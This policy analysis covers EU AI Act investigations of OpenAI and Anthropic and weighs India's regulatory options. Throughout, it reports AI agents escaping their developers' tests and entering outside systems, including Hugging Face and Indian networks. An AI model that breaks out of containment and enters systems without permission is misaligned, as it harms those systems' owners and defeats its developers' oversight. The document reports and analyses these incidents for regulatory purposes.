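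The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data. Arab48 instead links the 30 companies to safety, but Mondaq's account is more convincing because it gives the reason for each group of requests. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to the same maximum.

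The Commission then turned to the AI agents that had escaped over the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. Both developers replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

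The Commission reportedly plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said it would do so that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission had answers from both companies but had fined neither.

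#### Does the Act cover a test?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply to the escaped agents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing but said they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

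Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the developers failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The Act gives this some support because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. The companies could reply that a general duty can't cancel a specific exemption, though this reply would be weaker if the model under test was already on sale. Courts may eventually have to decide which argument is right.

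India can avoid this dispute because it has not yet written its law. It could make a developer's duty begin when an agent enters a computer in India without permission, whether the model is on sale, being tested or never meant for release.

### The attack on the Commission

On 22 October the Commission detected an attack on its own systems and took several applications offline. The disruption affected medical expense claims and left officials unable to use their personnel system for several days, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*. The Commission publicly confirmed the attack on 19 November, four weeks after detecting it and only after Politico had reported it.

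European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the attackers had misused a publicly available AI tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He would not name the tool, but Politico reported that CERT-EU had identified ARTEX, one of the tools CERT-In found in the attacks on Indian lenders. Regnier also said there was no evidence of a data breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole", which doesn't rule out a smaller one. Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) describes the attack as the first with an AI tool that the EU has reported.

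The AI Act could have done little to prevent this. ARTEX is a program that directs a model, so the duties on model developers don't cover it. If the attackers ran an open-weight model, any safeguards the Act required would have had to be in place before the model's release.

The Act is more useful against misuse of a closed model, which the developer still controls. It may also help with stray test agents if the Commission's reading of the exemption stands. But it can't get European defenders into a restricted access programme, because it lets the Commission take a model off the market but not make a developer offer one.

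### What India is planning

India has no AI law. In its AI governance guidelines of 5 November 2025, the IT ministry preferred targeted amendments to existing laws, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*. ETV Bharat's *TRAI Proposes Draft AI Guidelines For India's Telecom Sector* (2026) lists "Innovation over Restraint" as one of the guidelines' seven principles.

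The government changed its position in October 2026. On 8 October IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month as the basis for regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. Two weeks later he said the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law.

The ministry does not appear to have published the paper by early December. Officials said in late November that it was still in internal vetting and would go to other ministries before the public, according to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*. IT secretary S. Krishnan said on 25 November that it was in its "final stages" (ANI's *MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon*).

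The timetable looks optimistic. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reports that the public may get 60 days to comment and that the government is considering a bill in Parliament's Budget Session, which usually runs from late January to early April. If the paper came out on 15 December, comments would close on 13 February. Officials would then have less than two months to read them, finish the bill and get it to Parliament.

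Reports also differ on what the rules would contain. NDTV Profit's sources say the government is weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models, which is less definite than the launch tests in the headline. Officials cited by NDTV prefer to use existing laws where possible and add rules on liability and testing standards. The ministry is also exploring limits on how far AI agents can act on their own, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’*.

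Officials have not said whether the rules will cover foreign developers. Vaishnaw has said that physical boundaries do not exist in the digital world and that any initiative must be "globally aligned". He has also said that industry should take the main responsibility for safety, but not which companies he means. A law that covered only companies based in India would not cover any of the foreign tests that CERT-In disclosed in October.

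#### Stricter rules for critical sectors only

An IT ministry official told Hindustan Times that the government could be stricter in some critical sectors, but strict rules from the ministry would affect everyone (*As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*). The official wanted sector regulators to go ahead, as the financial regulators already have.

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines on 30 October. Telecom operators would be responsible for the AI they use, even if they bought it, and would have to report serious failures to TRAI. They would also have to put audit and accountability clauses in supplier contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Telecom regulatory body wants companies to report serious AI failures*. TelecomTalk's *TRAI Proposes That Telcos Track Customer Reports of AI Harm* reports that TRAI extended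 the deadline for comments to 4 December.

This approach can influence a foreign developer even if India claims no authority over it. Suppose an Indian operator buys an AI agent from an American company to manage its network. If the agent shuts down part of the network, the operator answers to TRAI, so it has a strong reason to demand a contract that requires the company to report faults promptly. A small operator might lack the bargaining power to get that term, but it could choose another supplier.

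The draft would not help a telecom operator if an agent it had never bought broke into its network during a test abroad. Barik's *Why India wants telecom operators to report critical AI cybersecurity incidents* mentions CERT-In's cases of stray agents as background to the draft. The victims in those cases were not the agents' customers, so a supplier contract would not have protected them.

### Does India have the EU's leverage?

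India has 971 million internet subscribers, more than twice the EU's population of about 450 million. Sam Altman said in early 2025 that India was OpenAI's second-largest market by users. Later that year, OpenAI offered Indians its cheaper ChatGPT Go subscription free for 12 months, which suggests that it wants Indian users but doesn't yet earn much from them.

The revenue a developer earns in a market matters because the developer can leave. Suppose a developer has global turnover of $20 billion and keeps a quarter of its sales as profit. The market shares below are assumptions because reliable figures for Indian revenue are hard to find.

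| | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed share of turnover | 20% | 2% |
| Yearly sales | $4 billion | $400 million |
| Yearly profit | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Maximum fine at 3% of global turnover | $600 million | $600 million |
| Time needed to earn back the fine | About 7 months | 6 years |

On these figures, a developer would probably stay in the EU and pay the fine, but might leave India to avoid one. A maximum fine of 10 per cent of Indian sales, or $40 million, would make leaving less likely. It would also be a weaker deterrent, although future growth in India gives developers another reason to cooperate.

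Past disputes suggest developers sometimes comply and sometimes hold back products. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, then restored it about four weeks later with changes the authority had asked for. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

Enforcement also needs staff. The EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office as enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, and a panel of 60 experts advises the office. Hiring 38 people would cost India ₹28.5 crore a year at the salary assumed earlier for an Indian testing team, ₹0.75 crore each. India can afford that, but it would struggle to find that many people who can question a developer's safety tests.

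American objections could matter more than any of this. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could worsen the dispute. India is in a weaker position because it depends on Washington for continued access to Mythos, and a large fine on Anthropic could put CERT-In's access at risk. India has given way on technology policy before. In April 2025, during trade talks with the United States, it abolished a 6 per cent tax on online advertising bought from foreign companies.

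### A full statute or a duty to notify?

| | Full statute like the AI Act | Narrow duty to notify incidents |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer must do | Test models, reduce risks, secure them and report incidents | Tell CERT-In and the victim when its agent enters an Indian system |
| What India needs | A new law, a regulator and expert testers | A CERT-In direction or a short law, and staff on duty day and night |
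| Main benefit | May prevent an intrusion | The victim can shut out the agent and check for damage |
| Main weakness | Developers may delay products, and Washington may object | It comes after the intrusion and depends on the developer noticing |

India should start with the duty to notify. The AI Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until two years later. If India passed a similar statute in April 2027 and took as long, enforcement would begin in April 2029. CERT-In could impose the duty by direction within months, though a short law would be safer because it could settle whether the duty applies to foreign developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome such a duty.

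A full statute could do more, because it can require developers to contain their agents before anything goes wrong. But India may get much of that benefit from the EU. If the Commission forces OpenAI to isolate its tests from the internet, those tests can't reach computers in India either. India would lose this benefit if the Commission dropped the cases under American pressure or lost them in court.

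The government could also use its purchasing to get developers to report intrusions. It plans to draw up a list of AI models approved for official use, and it could limit the list to models from developers that agree to report. That would need no new law or fines. A developer that refused would lose government business, but the condition would have no effect on a developer that doesn't want government customers.

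India could copy the EU's confidential channel for whistleblowers at little cost. The channel would make hidden intrusions more likely to come to light, because a developer's own engineers are most likely to know about them. India could promise to protect informants' identities, but it could not stop an American employer from firing them.

If India later wants safety assessments as well, it could accept the ones developers already prepare for the EU. This would cost the companies little and fit Vaishnaw's wish for global alignment. Indian officials could then focus on what the European documents are unlikely to cover, such as whether a model's safeguards work as well in Hindi or Tamil as they do in English.
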